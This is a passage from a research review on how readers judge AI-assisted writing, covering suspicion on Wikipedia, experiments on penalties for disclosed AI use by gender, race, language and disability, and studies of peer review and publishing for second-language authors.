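Zhu and Molnar's second experiment took place in mid-2025, and accusations of AI use have become much more visible since. On Wikipedia, editors placed about 190 AI notices a month up to November 2025 and about 920 a month from then until September 2026. The share of stated reasons that named some feature of the text fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026. By then, most reasons cited an outside authority instead, often just the noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up. The growth in notices partly reflects an organized campaign, in which three editors placed about 70% of all the notices, and there may also have been more AI text to find. But the number of editors placing notices also rose, from 128 in June to 163 in September.

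Readers also dismiss texts with "ai;dr" ("AI; didn't read"), a variation on "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read"). Furze traces the term to a joke on the social network Mastodon in September 2024. It caught on only in February 2026, after one developer used it about an AI safety researcher's long resignation letter and another asked in a widely read blog post why anyone should read what nobody "could be bothered to write". Furze points out that readers who use it can't see how the writer worked.

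These examples come from people who look for AI or enjoy criticizing in public, so they don't show what an ordinary person thinks when a friend sends a message. Even in Dibia's sample of unhappy reviews, collected in early 2026, only about 4% alleged AI authorship, and over a third of those accusations concerned books about generative AI. Readers may suspect AI without saying so in a review, but the books that drew accusations ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) suggests that people still respond to AI-written posts, although those who write with AI may be better at attracting attention.

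Molnar told Dolan that suspicion is routine in universities, where some instructors see AI in work that may be entirely human, and that people elsewhere seem not to think about it. This is probably still the best description, except that suspicion is now also common on Wikipedia and parts of social media. Employers may be suspicious too, because they read so many similar letters. Molnar and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes make people more vigilant, or whether readers have to be fooled once before they start looking for AI. The original experiment found almost no suspicion. Until someone repeats it, that result is weak evidence about how a hiring manager reads a cover letter in late 2026, and somewhat better evidence about how people read a note from a friend.

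Writers have begun to adapt whether or not their own readers suspect AI. Hale (2026) reports in *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* that professional content creators now have this fear too. Morgenstern and her co-authors admit that they hesitated over every em dash in their own paper. Humanizer, an add-on for AI agents, removes the signs of AI writing listed by Wikipedia's editors. By November 2026, it had over 63,400 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, on the software site GitHub. Anyone using a chatbot can run such a tool in seconds, but a nurse who learned "crucial" and "furthermore" from a textbook, and doesn't know that these words now look suspicious, will leave them in.

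## Experiments that vary who the writer is

Suppose Ms. Hall learns that a chatbot helped both the nurse and her colleague, whose first language is English, write their letters. She may judge the nurse less harshly because the nurse had a better reason to use it. But she may also become more doubtful about the nurse's English, while assuming that the colleague was simply busy. Dupree and Liang (2026), in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use*, expect readers to judge people like the nurse more harshly. They argue that people picture the typical AI user as young, white, male and well off, so AI use seems normal for someone who fits that description. When a woman, a Black student or a disabled job candidate uses AI, they expect readers to be more likely to think that the person is covering up a lack of ability or effort. This is a theory, and they present no data of their own.

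To test whether the effect of AI help on readers' judgments depends on who the writer is, researchers have to vary both. Few experiments do this, and most of those that do concern gender or race, not language or disability.

### Native and non-native applicants

The experiment closest to the nurse's case appeared in 2022, before ChatGPT. In *Effects of Using Artificial Intelligence on Interpersonal Perceptions of Job Applicants*, Weiss, Liu and colleagues showed 244 Americans a profile and an application email from a bilingual candidate with the gender-neutral name Jamie. The profile listed English as either Jamie's native language or an additional one, and the other language was Chinese, French, Spanish, Russian or German. Half of the readers also saw a bold orange note above the email stating that the candidate had used AI technology "to write or revise this message".

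The note lowered readers' ratings of Jamie's warmth, competence and social attractiveness, as well as their intention to hire Jamie. The published statistics imply a drop of about 0.5 standard deviations for hiring intention and 0.3 for competence, with warmth and social attractiveness in between. Jamie's first language had no significant effect on any of the ratings, although Weiss and colleagues had expected readers to favor native speakers. The AI penalty also did not differ significantly between native and non-native applicants.

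This is less reassuring for the nurse than it looks. Jamie's first language appeared in a single, easily overlooked line of the profile. The researchers varied that line but not the English in the email, so readers had no foreign-sounding sentences to react to. Readers also couldn't tell whether the AI had corrected a few verbs or written the whole email. That difference may matter more for a second-language writer, who has an obvious reason to want corrections.

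In a second study, Weiss and colleagues tested whether readers object to AI specifically or to any help. They gave some of 261 new readers a note saying that AI had helped Jamie, gave others a note saying that a friend had helped, and gave the rest no note. The table shows the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating of Jamie | No note | Help from a friend | Help from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
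| Competence | 3.67 | 3.15 | 3.34 |
| Hiring intention | 3.38 | 2.92 | 2.85 |
| Warmth | 3.47 | 3.32 | 3.09 |
| Social attractiveness | 3.19 | 2.96 | 2.64 |

A friend's help significantly reduced Jamie's perceived competence and readers' intention to hire, and AI help did not reduce either significantly more. Only AI help made Jamie seem significantly less warm and less socially attractive. If the nurse mentioned that a native-speaking friend had corrected her letter, it might hurt her standing with Ms. Hall about as much as mentioning a chatbot would. But this study did not vary Jamie's first language, so it can't show whether readers are more forgiving when someone who needs help with English gets it.

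### How large a difference a study can miss

When researchers find no significant difference between two penalties, the penalties may be equal, or the study may be too small to detect a difference. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which requires a true effect about 2.8 times the *standard error*, a measure of how much an estimate would vary if researchers repeated the study with new participants.

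Weiss and colleagues measured the average AI penalty by comparing about 122 readers who saw the note with 122 who did not. In standard deviations, that gives:

standard error of the average penalty = √(1/122 + 1/122) = 0.13

They could therefore reliably detect a penalty of about 0.36, which was enough for most of what they found. To compare the penalties of native and non-native applicants, they had to split the readers into four groups of about 61:

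standard error of the difference between penalties = √(1/61 + 1/61 + 1/61 + 1/61) = 0.26

Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.72, so the experiment could reliably detect only a difference larger than the average penalty. Suppose the penalty from the note was 0.65 standard deviations for non-native applicants and 0.15 for native applicants. The average would be 0.4, in line with the study, but the penalty for non-native applicants would be more than four times as large. An experiment of this size would have had only an even chance of detecting that difference.

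Researchers need far more readers to compare two penalties than to measure the average penalty. About 200 readers are enough to detect an average penalty of 0.4, but it takes more than 3,000 to tell a penalty of 0.5 from one of 0.3. With the same readers, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average. The difference here, 0.2, is also half as large as the average penalty, so the standard error has to shrink to a quarter before researchers can detect the difference equally well. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so this takes 16 times as many readers.

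The null result does rule out an extreme difference, since the study would almost certainly have detected it if non-native applicants had lost a full standard deviation more than native ones. Ms. Hall may still be moderately more willing to penalize the nurse than the colleague, or moderately less willing.

### Whom readers suspect

Outside experiments, readers usually aren't told whether a writer used AI, so a group can also lose out because readers suspect its members more often. Kadoma and colleagues tested this part of their idea of perceptual harm in three experiments with mock freelancers. Readers thought they were helping to review marketing professionals. They each saw four profiles, each with a name, a portrait and a press release of 300 to 400 words. The researchers told readers that the freelancers might have used AI, and asked how likely this was in each case, how good the writing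 was and whether they would hire the person.

People wrote all the press releases. The researchers then made half sound more like AI by adding wordy phrases to three sentences and replacing common words with rarer ones. For example, "friendly villagers" in a game announcement became "affable villagers". Every reader saw both groups in both styles. The table shows how often readers thought AI had probably or definitely written the text.

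| Experiment | Readers | Share suspected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 334 | Men 42.2%, women 35.3% | Significant |
| Race | 334 | White men 40.2%, Black men 37.2% | Not significant |
| Nationality | 272 | East Asian names 42.0%, white American names 35.1% | Significant only in the simpler analysis |

Kadoma and colleagues had predicted the results for gender and nationality. They expected readers to associate new technology with men, and to assume that someone called Jun Liu or Fai Zhang would need help with English. The explanation about English is the one relevant to the nurse, but the experiment can't confirm it, because readers may instead have held a stereotype about Asians and technology.

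The gap for East Asian names was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style (p = .261). This doesn't mean style caused the gap, because both groups appeared equally often in each style. The larger analysis also estimated whether the gap varied with style, which probably left less data for estimating the gap itself.

Comparing the experiments gives another reason for caution. All three used the same two names for the white men, Brett Larsen and Graham Meyer. Readers suspected them 42.2% of the time when the other profiles were of women, 40.2% when they were of Black men, and 35.1% when they were of East Asian men. That spread is as wide as the gaps between the groups. Perhaps readers judge freelancers against the others on the list, in which case Ms. Hall's suspicion of the nurse would depend on the rest of the pile. Or the rates may vary a good deal by chance, and then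 gaps of seven percentage points are not very reliable evidence of a difference between groups.

The race result may not hold for Black writers whom readers take to be poor, because the researchers chose first names associated with high socioeconomic status for both racial groups. Dupree and Liang cite evidence that Black students are more than twice as likely as white students to face false accusations of AI plagiarism. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because teachers know more about their students than a name and a portrait, and they have other grounds for suspicion, good and bad.

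### What suspicion costs each group

Readers who felt sure that a person had written the press release rated their likelihood of hiring the freelancer at about 75 out of 100. Those who felt sure that AI had written it rated their likelihood at about 40, and they also rated the writing lower. These differences were similar whether the freelancer was a man or a woman, was Black or white, or had an East Asian or a white American name, with no significant interaction in any of the three experiments.

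Kadoma and colleagues measured suspicion rather than assigning it, so suspicion may not have caused the whole 35-point gap. A reader who found a press release dull may have suspected AI for that reason, and would not have hired its author anyway. The researchers' edits probably made suspicion harder to separate from writing quality, since "affable villagers" is worse writing as well as more like a chatbot's. In the race experiment, readers gave the edited texts lower quality ratings even at the same level of suspicion. Asking every reader about AI may also have led them to give it more weight than they would in an ordinary hiring decision.

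Another limitation is that the researchers compared groups only among freelancers whom readers suspected equally. This shows whether suspicion lowers one group's ratings more than another's, but it leaves out the disadvantage of being suspected more often. If suspicion itself lowered the hiring rating by 35 points, a group that readers suspected 7 percentage points more often would lose an extra 0.07 × 35, or about 2.5 points out of 100, on average. Under Kadoma and colleagues' definition, that would be a perceptual harm even though each suspected person lost the same amount. In the gender experiment, this harm would fall on men.

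### One article with many authors

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, had many more readers and told them about the AI instead of letting them guess. They first tried showing each person several articles by different authors, but pilot participants quickly realized that the study was about bias. So in the final version, each of 1,970 people read the same human-written health news article next to a photo and short biography of its supposed author. The author was Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. Half of the readers also saw a line stating that AI tools had assisted with the article, which made eighteen versions in all.

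Readers who saw the AI line rated the article lower (p = .021) on an average of trustworthiness, comprehensiveness, writing quality and willingness to share. The drop was less than 0.15 points on a 1-to-7 scale, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations, and did not vary significantly with the author's race or gender.

Even this large study had little power to compare such small penalties. About 1,300 of the readers saw either a man or a woman as the author, enough to reliably detect a difference in penalties of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is three times the average penalty. If the penalty had been 0.2 for women and zero for men, the researchers would probably have missed the difference. But they would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.5, which Weiss and colleagues had an even chance of missing. Large differences in the penalty by race or gender are therefore unlikely, at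 least for a news article with a vague, one-line disclosure.

Some readers also missed what the researchers had varied. Afterward, 79% correctly recalled whether there had been an AI disclosure, 78% recalled the author's race and 73% the gender, but only 53% got all three right. A reader who doesn't notice that the author is a woman can't penalize her for it, so the experiment may understate unequal treatment by attentive readers. Outside the experiment, too, few people check who wrote a health article, but Ms. Hall will certainly look at the name on an application.

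Cheong and colleagues gave the same eighteen versions to two AI models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and collected 1,260 ratings from each. Both models rated the article lower when it carried the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini by 0.11 points and Qwen by 0.13. Unlike the human readers, they also treated demographic groups differently. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points above men. These gaps largely disappeared when the disclosure was included.

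The favored groups lost more by disclosing, but mostly fell only to the level of the other groups. The researchers suspect that training meant to prevent bias had led the models to favor some groups, and that this preference breaks down when the context changes. They may have found an interaction in the models but not in people partly because the models' answers vary less. However, 1,260 ratings from one model are more like one reader answering many times than like 1,260 readers, and another model can behave differently. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), newer models did not rate research papers significantly lower for disclosing AI help with writing, code or research, although they did mark down papers whose stated author was an AI.

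### Women who use AI

The best-known evidence of an unequal penalty comes from software engineering. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same piece of Python code. Some reviewers believed that its author had used AI, and some believed that the author was a woman. *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that AI use lowered the perceived competence of male engineers by 0.41 points on an 11-point scale and that of female engineers by 0.83. Reviewers rated women's competence about 0.35 points below men's when no AI was involved, and about 0.77 points below when it was.

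The measured penalty was twice as large for women, but the difference between the two drops is only 0.21 standard deviations, and a study of this size can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.35. The published figures imply a p-value of about .09 for the difference. The penalty is probably larger for women, but there is a fair chance that a repeat of the experiment would find little or no difference.

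The gap was widest when men who did not use AI judged women who did. These reviewers took off 1.79 points, or 26% according to LeadDev, a site for engineering managers. Engineers who used AI imposed no significant penalty, which fits other experiments in which frequent users were more forgiving. But the harshest reviewers were a fraction of the sample, and a large effect in a subgroup is more likely to be partly due to chance than one in the whole sample.

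Reviewers thought less of the engineer when AI had helped, but they rated the code itself about equally good either way (p = .265). They credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted code and men with 40%, although this did not explain the difference in perceived competence.

Code differs from a letter in ways that could matter, since a reviewer can read code to see whether it works and doesn't look to it for sincerity or warmth. Women in engineering also face doubts about their technical ability that women applying for nursing jobs may not. Reif and colleagues looked at many occupations and found a penalty that did not depend on gender.

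An unequal penalty can also do harm by discouraging the people it affects most from using AI. At the technology company Acar and colleagues studied, 43% of male engineers and 31% of female engineers had tried the company's AI coding assistant after a year. In a survey of 919 engineers, those who expected their manager to think less of them for using it were less likely to use it. Women expected this slightly more than men, but both groups averaged below 2 on a 7-point scale, so fear of being judged can explain only part of the gap in use.

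Two other studies of gender use tasks closer to writing, but their results are harder to interpret. *AI generated identical résumés for a man and a woman* (Pringle, 2026) describes a think tank's survey in which 1,000 British adults judged the same résumé under the name Emily or James Clarke. Emily's readers were 22% more likely than James's to question whether the applicant could be trusted. One reader thought James "just needed a bit of help putting it together". But all the readers knew AI had helped, so the survey can't show whether they held AI use against Emily in particular or would have preferred James anyway.

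Participants in pretests for *Judging AI at Work*, a survey experiment presented in August 2026, read performance reviews of employees who did or did not use AI. They were more likely to think that women in IT were gaining an unfair advantage, including women who used no AI. This looks more like a general bias against women in IT than a penalty for using AI.

The results for gender suggest that readers may be more likely to suspect men than women of using AI, and also more forgiving of men who use it, as one would expect if readers think of AI as a man's tool. Kadoma and colleagues' experiment supports the first claim but not the second, since its readers marked down men and women equally when they suspected them equally. The evidence that readers forgive men more comes mainly from a study of code.

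### Disability and the reason for using AI

Readers who stereotype disabled people as lazy might see AI use as confirmation. Ameri, Kurtzberg and Su (2025), in *Shortcut or Sellout?*, tested this by asking more than 2,000 people to imagine managing an employee called Alex. Alex sometimes needed extra flexible days because of a long commute, chronic pain or depression, depending on the version. In an email, Alex warmly thanked the manager for support in a difficult time and asked for a raise. The manager then overheard Alex say that AI had written the whole email, that a job coach had, or that Alex had insisted on writing it personally. Alex's gender also varied.

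Readers trusted Alex less with depression than with chronic pain, and they also saw a woman with depression as more arrogant and less warm. They reacted even more strongly to Alex's use of AI, which some called "cheating". Help from AI hurt Alex more than help from a job coach on every measure, including trust and the chance of getting the raise. But it hurt Alex no more when Alex was disabled than when Alex had a long commute.

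With eighteen versions of the story, the researchers could reliably detect a difference in penalties between an employee with depression and one without a disability only if it was around 0.4 standard deviations or more. The self-written email probably also made the average penalty look larger, since some readers of that version rewarded Alex for "dedication to authenticity".

Readers judged the writer less favorably here for using AI than for using a job coach, whereas Weiss and colleagues found that using AI was no worse than getting a friend's help for judgments of competence and hiring. The emails may explain the difference, since Jamie's was a routine application, while Alex's was full of personal gratitude that a coach would have had to hear about before helping.

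Alex's disability was also unrelated to the writing, since chronic pain and depression were the reason for the flexible days, not for the AI use. The result may not apply to a dyslexic employee who uses a chatbot to fix spelling, or to someone who dictates notes because typing hurts. No published experiment appears to have told readers that a writer used AI because of a disability or a second language, though many of these writers would give that reason if asked.

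It isn't clear how readers would respond to a writer who explains why they used AI. A good reason should make the writer look less lazy, although in the University of Kent's research, good reasons did not fully protect people who used AI for personal messages from being judged negatively. The explanation also reveals something about the writer. If the nurse tells Ms. Hall that she used ChatGPT to correct her English because it is her second language, she discloses something the corrections may have hidden. An employee who mentions depression to explain an AI-written email may lose more trust by mentioning it than by using AI.

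Researchers could separate these effects by comparing four versions of the same letter: one with no note, one that mentions only that English is the writer's second language, one that mentions only the AI, and one that gives the second language as the reason for using AI. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment that already varied the writer's motive. Office workers judged the same email from a colleague, with notes that differed in how much they disclosed about the AI and why the colleague had used it. Adding reasons such as "I'm dyslexic" or "English isn't my first language" would be easy, but recruiting the few thousand readers needed to compare the results properly would be more expensive.

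People are making disclosure rules without this evidence. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini (2025) gives up an earlier preference for mandatory disclosure in scientific publishing, partly because a requirement could increase bias against non-native speakers. The experiments neither show nor rule out that readers penalize non-native writers more for the same disclosure.

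Even if the penalty is the same for everyone, a disclosure rule could lower these writers' ratings more on average, because more of them use AI. Suppose each disclosure lowers a paper's rating by 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the drop for the health article. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the rate of LLM use in biomedicine at 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for papers from other countries. If everyone who used an LLM disclosed it, the average rating would fall by 0.037 standard deviations for the first group and 0.072 for the second.

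## Evidence from peer review and scientific publishing

In most of these experiments, volunteers rated texts whose writers had nothing to gain or lose. When scientists submit a paper, the readers decide whether to publish it, and the writer's career may depend on that decision. Many scientists write in a second language because the most prestigious venues publish in English. Lepp and Smith note that the 100 top-ranked publications in computer science appear only in English. They also found that 83 of the 504 criteria in the reviewing guidelines of 56 leading science and engineering publications concerned clarity. Some venues publish their reviews, even of rejected papers, so researchers can see what readers objected to. However, AI help and writers' nationalities are not randomly assigned, so differences in the reviews may have other causes.

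### Reviews of 20,827 papers

Lepp and Smith collected 76,453 reviews of 20,827 submissions to the 2018 to 2024 meetings of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR is a prestigious machine-learning conference where authors and reviewers do not see each other's names.

To find the comments on writing, the researchers trained two language models on review sentences that graduate students had labeled by hand. One model classified sentences as praise or criticism of the paper. The other classified them by six criteria: clarity, accuracy, novelty, thoroughness, consistency and replicability. Clarity covered structure as well as grammar, so a complaint about the order of the sections counted. The average review had 29 sentences, about two of which criticized clarity.

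ICLR has no reliable record of authors' first languages. Lepp and Smith instead took the country of the earliest institution each author listed, and checked whether Stanford requires applicants from that country to take the TOEFL, a test of English. Their regression has this form:

outcome = constant + b × share of authors in TOEFL countries + controls + paper effect + error

The outcome is a review's overall rating, or the number of sentences in it that praise or criticize clarity. The regression controls for the numbers of sentences praising and criticizing the paper on the other criteria, the review's length, and how international that year's authors were. The paper effect accounts for several reviewers reading the same paper. In effect, the coefficient b shows whether papers with more authors in TOEFL countries did worse than other papers that got similar amounts of praise and criticism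 for accuracy, novelty and so on.

| Outcome | b before ChatGPT | b after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | −0.042 | −0.026 |
| Sentences criticizing clarity | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Sentences praising clarity | −0.018 | −0.008 (not significant) |

They did slightly worse on all three. The units appear to be standard deviations, so b is the change in the outcome when the share of authors rises by one standard deviation. The size is easiest to work out for a parallel analysis of authors in Asia. Before ChatGPT, a paper with only Asian institutions scored about 0.18 points lower on a ten-point scale than a paper with none, and received one more complaint about clarity for every five reviews. Afterward, the gaps shrank to about 0.07 points and one more complaint for every 27 reviews. Such small differences matter mainly to papers close to the cutoff for acceptance.

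Lepp and Smith call the change after ChatGPT muted because the error bars for the two periods mostly overlap, but "uncertain" would be more accurate. A change can be statistically significant even when error bars overlap, and the three gaps in the table shrank by 39% to 54%. A direct comparison of the published figures gives p-values of about .06 for the rating, .13 for criticism and .16 for praise. For authors in Asia, the gaps in ratings and in criticism both shrank significantly (p < .01). The rating gap for authors in China nearly disappeared, from −0.031 to −0.003, although reviewers were almost as reluctant as before to praise the clarity of their papers.

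It is also unclear how much of the change is due to ChatGPT. The later period appears to include the 2023 conference, whose submissions were due in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Lepp and Smith use an estimate that about 20% of later submissions contained substantial AI-generated text. If AI had closed the gap completely for those papers and had no effect on the rest, the average gap would have shrunk by about a fifth, unless the authors who used AI were mostly in TOEFL countries. Many other authors may have used AI for light corrections, or something else may have changed, such as who submitted papers or how people wrote reviews.

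The gap also doesn't prove that reviewers were biased, because the papers differed in their science as well as their English. If papers from TOEFL countries were harder to follow, fair reviewers would complain about them more. The controls count sentences, so one about a fatal flaw counts as much as one about a missing citation. The controls could also hide some bias. If a reviewer who looks down on foreign authors also calls their work unoriginal, controlling for comments on novelty removes that part of the difference. But some reviewers did think about who the authors were. One complained of mistakes that "a proficient English speaker" should correct.

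### "ChatGPT style" as a sign of origin

Lepp and Smith also interviewed 14 people involved in ICLR. Thirteen were researchers whose first language was not English, and the other was an area chair, who oversees reviewers. All 14 had experience as reviewers.

Several interviewees said that missing plurals, wrong tenses or long, clumsy sentences made them think an author was not a native speaker, and that this made them doubt the science. One interviewee, who was from China himself, graded papers more harshly if he thought the authors were in China. In his own papers, he avoided certain phrases so that reviewers would not guess where he came from. Another interviewee thought readers would blame typos in a paper from Princeton on haste, but would blame the same typos in a paper from a non-English-speaking country on poor English.

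After ChatGPT came out, reviewers saw fewer grammatical errors and began to notice other features of the writing. One said that a paper mostly in "GPT-style" left a bad impression, because non-native speakers use the tool more and are less likely to notice when its phrases are unusual in English papers. Interviewees mentioned flowery language and words such as "delve". One took concise writing with plenty of jargon as a sign of a native speaker or an experienced researcher. Another said "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" when she realized she had said she could not trust either authors who made mistakes or authors whose writing showed signs of AI.

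Authors knew about this and tried to avoid it. They had ChatGPT correct their grammar, then took out whatever sounded like ChatGPT. "You cannot sound like GPT", one explained. Spotting those phrases takes a good ear for English, which many of them had wanted the software to supply. Several also said they got less help from other people than before. One said that senior students and a supervisor used to correct the wording of papers, but now commented only on the larger points and left the grammar to the author.

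The interviews show that some reviewers read AI style as foreign, but not how many do. Only 25 people responded to the invitations, and the reviewers who described these habits were mostly second-language writers, who may notice such signs more than native speakers do. Several admitted that their guesses about authors had become unreliable, which could explain why the gaps in the reviews shrank even though the prejudice remained. In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp adds that such stereotypes save reviewers time, and that the pace of computer science publishing may encourage people to rely on them.

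### Moving toward American English

Studies of the papers themselves are more encouraging for second-language writers than studies of the reviews. Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025), in *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, studied 5.65 million English-language articles from 2021 to 2024, each with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers, then calculated how similar each was to American papers from the same field and year. The average similarity was 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

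They counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained at least one typical AI word, such as "delve", whose use in that field had at least quadrupled since 2021. Then they checked whether AI-assisted papers had moved closer to American ones than other papers in the same journal and year had:

convergence = (AI-assisted − other papers, 2024) − (AI-assisted − other papers, 2022)

Convergence was 0.004 in 2024, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, up from 0.002 in 2023. It did not rise between 2021 and 2022. It was slightly stronger for the authors who should need language help most: teams from a single country (0.005, against 0.003 for international teams) and those from countries whose languages are far from English (0.005, against 0.004 for those with closer languages). Filimonovic and colleagues also report more convergence in lower-impact journals, but their published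 2024 estimates for lower- and higher-impact journals are both 0.004.

Convergence was about the same when the researchers compared the papers only with American ones from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. This suggests that foreign papers became more American, and didn't just pick up the same chatbot vocabulary as papers everywhere else. But when the researchers required two AI words instead of one, convergence was smaller and appeared only in 2024.

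The remaining differences are considerable. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts written in 2020 by researchers in China, as well as abstracts by native English speakers. Both sets gained longer words and simpler sentences, but the differences between them largely remained. Utami and Sasano found that most of the change that made authors' first languages harder to identify came before ChatGPT. One of their models scored 0.73 at guessing first languages from abstracts published up to 2015, 0.64 for those from 2016 to 2022, and 0.62 for those from 2023 to 2025. The last drop was not significant. They suggest that the turning point was much better machine translation, which arrived around 2016. With only 50 abstracts per language in each period, they could have missed a modest effect of ChatGPT, but their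 models recognized Chinese authors about as well as ever.

Even if authors' writing converged completely, that would not show that readers treated them equally. Filimonovic and colleagues studied only published papers, so they cannot tell whether AI helped anyone get published. They also leave open whether the convergence means that more people can take part in science or that everyone depends more on a single standard of English.

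### More papers, and polish that proves less

Second-language writers who use AI also seem to produce more. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analyzed 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before or without formal publication) from January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers counted authors as AI users from the first abstract that their detection method flagged, then compared AI users' output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts. Output rose by 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science).

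The increases were largest for researchers with Asian names at institutions in Asia: 43% on arXiv and about 89% on the other two sites. For researchers with white-sounding names in English-speaking countries, they ranged from 24% to 46%. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that AI reduces the burden of writing in a second language. This is plausible, but part of the increase may come from how they identified AI users. Researchers post more abstracts in a busy year, so the method is more likely to flag one of them when their output is already rising. The researchers acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

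An increase in a researcher's publications can also hide harsher treatment by editors. Suppose a researcher in Seoul posts 19 papers instead of 10 over several years, and journals accept 25% of them instead of 40%. She publishes about five papers instead of four, even though editors treat each one more harshly. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study reporting that growth in publications has not closed the gap in output between native and non-native speakers.

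Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex prose still indicates good research. They measured complexity with the Flesch formula, which uses word and sentence length, and judged quality by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024.

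Under Spence's theory, the link should vanish, not reverse. Kusumegi and colleagues think that complex AI prose often disguises weak research. But they measure quality by reviewers' decisions and scores, and some reviewers told Lepp and Smith that AI style put them off. If the most elaborate AI prose is also the easiest to recognize, the reversal could be partly due to reviewers penalizing suspected AI use. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on how reviewers felt about the writing, such as whether the results replicate.

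### Getting accepted

The closest evidence on acceptance comes from one management journal, *Organization Science*. For *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) had access to all 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and the editors' decisions. They estimated AI use with the detection program Pangram, mostly from abstracts. Teams based entirely at institutions in non-native English-speaking countries were among the most likely to write with AI, but it did not help them in review and may have hurt them. The journal's *More Versus Better, Part III* adds that editors reject most AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, and rarely invite the authors to revise them.

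This counts against the idea that AI has made publishing more equal, but we can learn little from it about authors who use AI only to correct their English. Gartenberg and colleagues treat a score below 15% as little or no AI writing, and their own article, lightly copyedited with AI, scored 8.8%. A team that wrote its own paper and had a chatbot fix the grammar could therefore count as not having used AI. Teams that let AI write most of an abstract may also have had weaker papers to begin with, or less time to work on them.

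The journal's editors also report that writing has deteriorated since ChatGPT, based partly on a fall in Flesch scores, which measure how easy a text is to read. Kusumegi and colleagues reversed the same formula to measure complexity, which was once associated with success. Both teams found that AI-assisted prose is harder to read, but only the editors treat that as a sign of worse writing.

Editors have less time for each paper. Submissions to *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel discussion among journal editors, one editor said he had become quicker to reject papers that seemed incoherent or unsuitable, and acknowledged that strong work could be rejected without an expert reading it. Another emphasized how much AI helps second-language authors express their ideas. These views are compatible, because clearer English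 helps only if someone reads far enough to notice the ideas.

Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on prose may pay more attention to authors' reputations and institutions, which would undo some of the benefit for outsiders. They did not test this, but names and institutions seem to have mattered before ChatGPT. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* describes an analysis of 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances* from 2016 to 2020. The journals accepted 8.3% of papers from the United States or Canada and 2.5% of those from China. The papers may have differed in quality, so this gap alone does not establish discrimination. But researchers in the West with Chinese-sounding names also did worse. Many of them presumably write excellent English, so help from a chatbot would probably not remove their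 disadvantage.

### Country as a stand-in for language

None of these studies had data on authors' first languages. They used institutions as a proxy, sometimes combined with names, and they classified countries differently. Lepp and Smith put South Africa among the countries whose applicants need an English test, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues count it as native English-speaking. Ten of the 13 second-language researchers whom Lepp and Smith interviewed lived abroad, in the United States, Britain, Canada or Singapore. Applicants from those four countries are exempt from the test, so Lepp and Smith's regression would group these researchers with native speakers unless they had listed an earlier institution in their home country.

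Such mistakes mix the two groups and usually make a gap in treatment look smaller than it is. But countries also differ in things besides language, including money, training, access to well-known collaborators and research topics, and these differences can make the gap look larger. *Conversion Without Redistribution* (2026) argues that AI makes it easier to turn research into a publishable English paper but does not directly give anyone more data, funding, contacts or reputation. On that view, authors in poorer countries would still publish less even if AI removed the language barrier entirely.

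*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) reports that AI-assisted biomedical papers more often have first authors in non-English-speaking countries than other papers do. Because the comparison includes only published papers, this could mean that AI helped these authors get published, or only that authors who would have been published anyway now use AI.

A journal could test whether AI language correction helps second-language authors get published by offering it free to a random half of those who submit papers, before any editor reads their work. If editors then accepted more papers from that half, the difference could be attributed to the correction. The journal could also ask all authors for their first language and compare the remaining gap in acceptance rates between native speakers and second-language authors when names are visible and when they are hidden.

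## Evidence from hiring and freelance markets

Freelance websites such as Upwork and Freelancer.com record who applied for each job, what they wrote, whom the employer chose and how the work turned out. These employers pay the person they choose, unlike the volunteers in mock hiring experiments. Most of the jobs are small remote projects, such as programming or design work, and many applicants write in a second language.

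### Correcting résumés at random

*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports a randomized trial run in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The trial included 480,948 people who signed up for work on a large freelance site. As they wrote their profiles, which serve as résumés on the site, half of them got a tool that underlined problems with spelling, grammar, word choice and style, and suggested fixes. The tool did not draft any text, and the résumés did not get longer.

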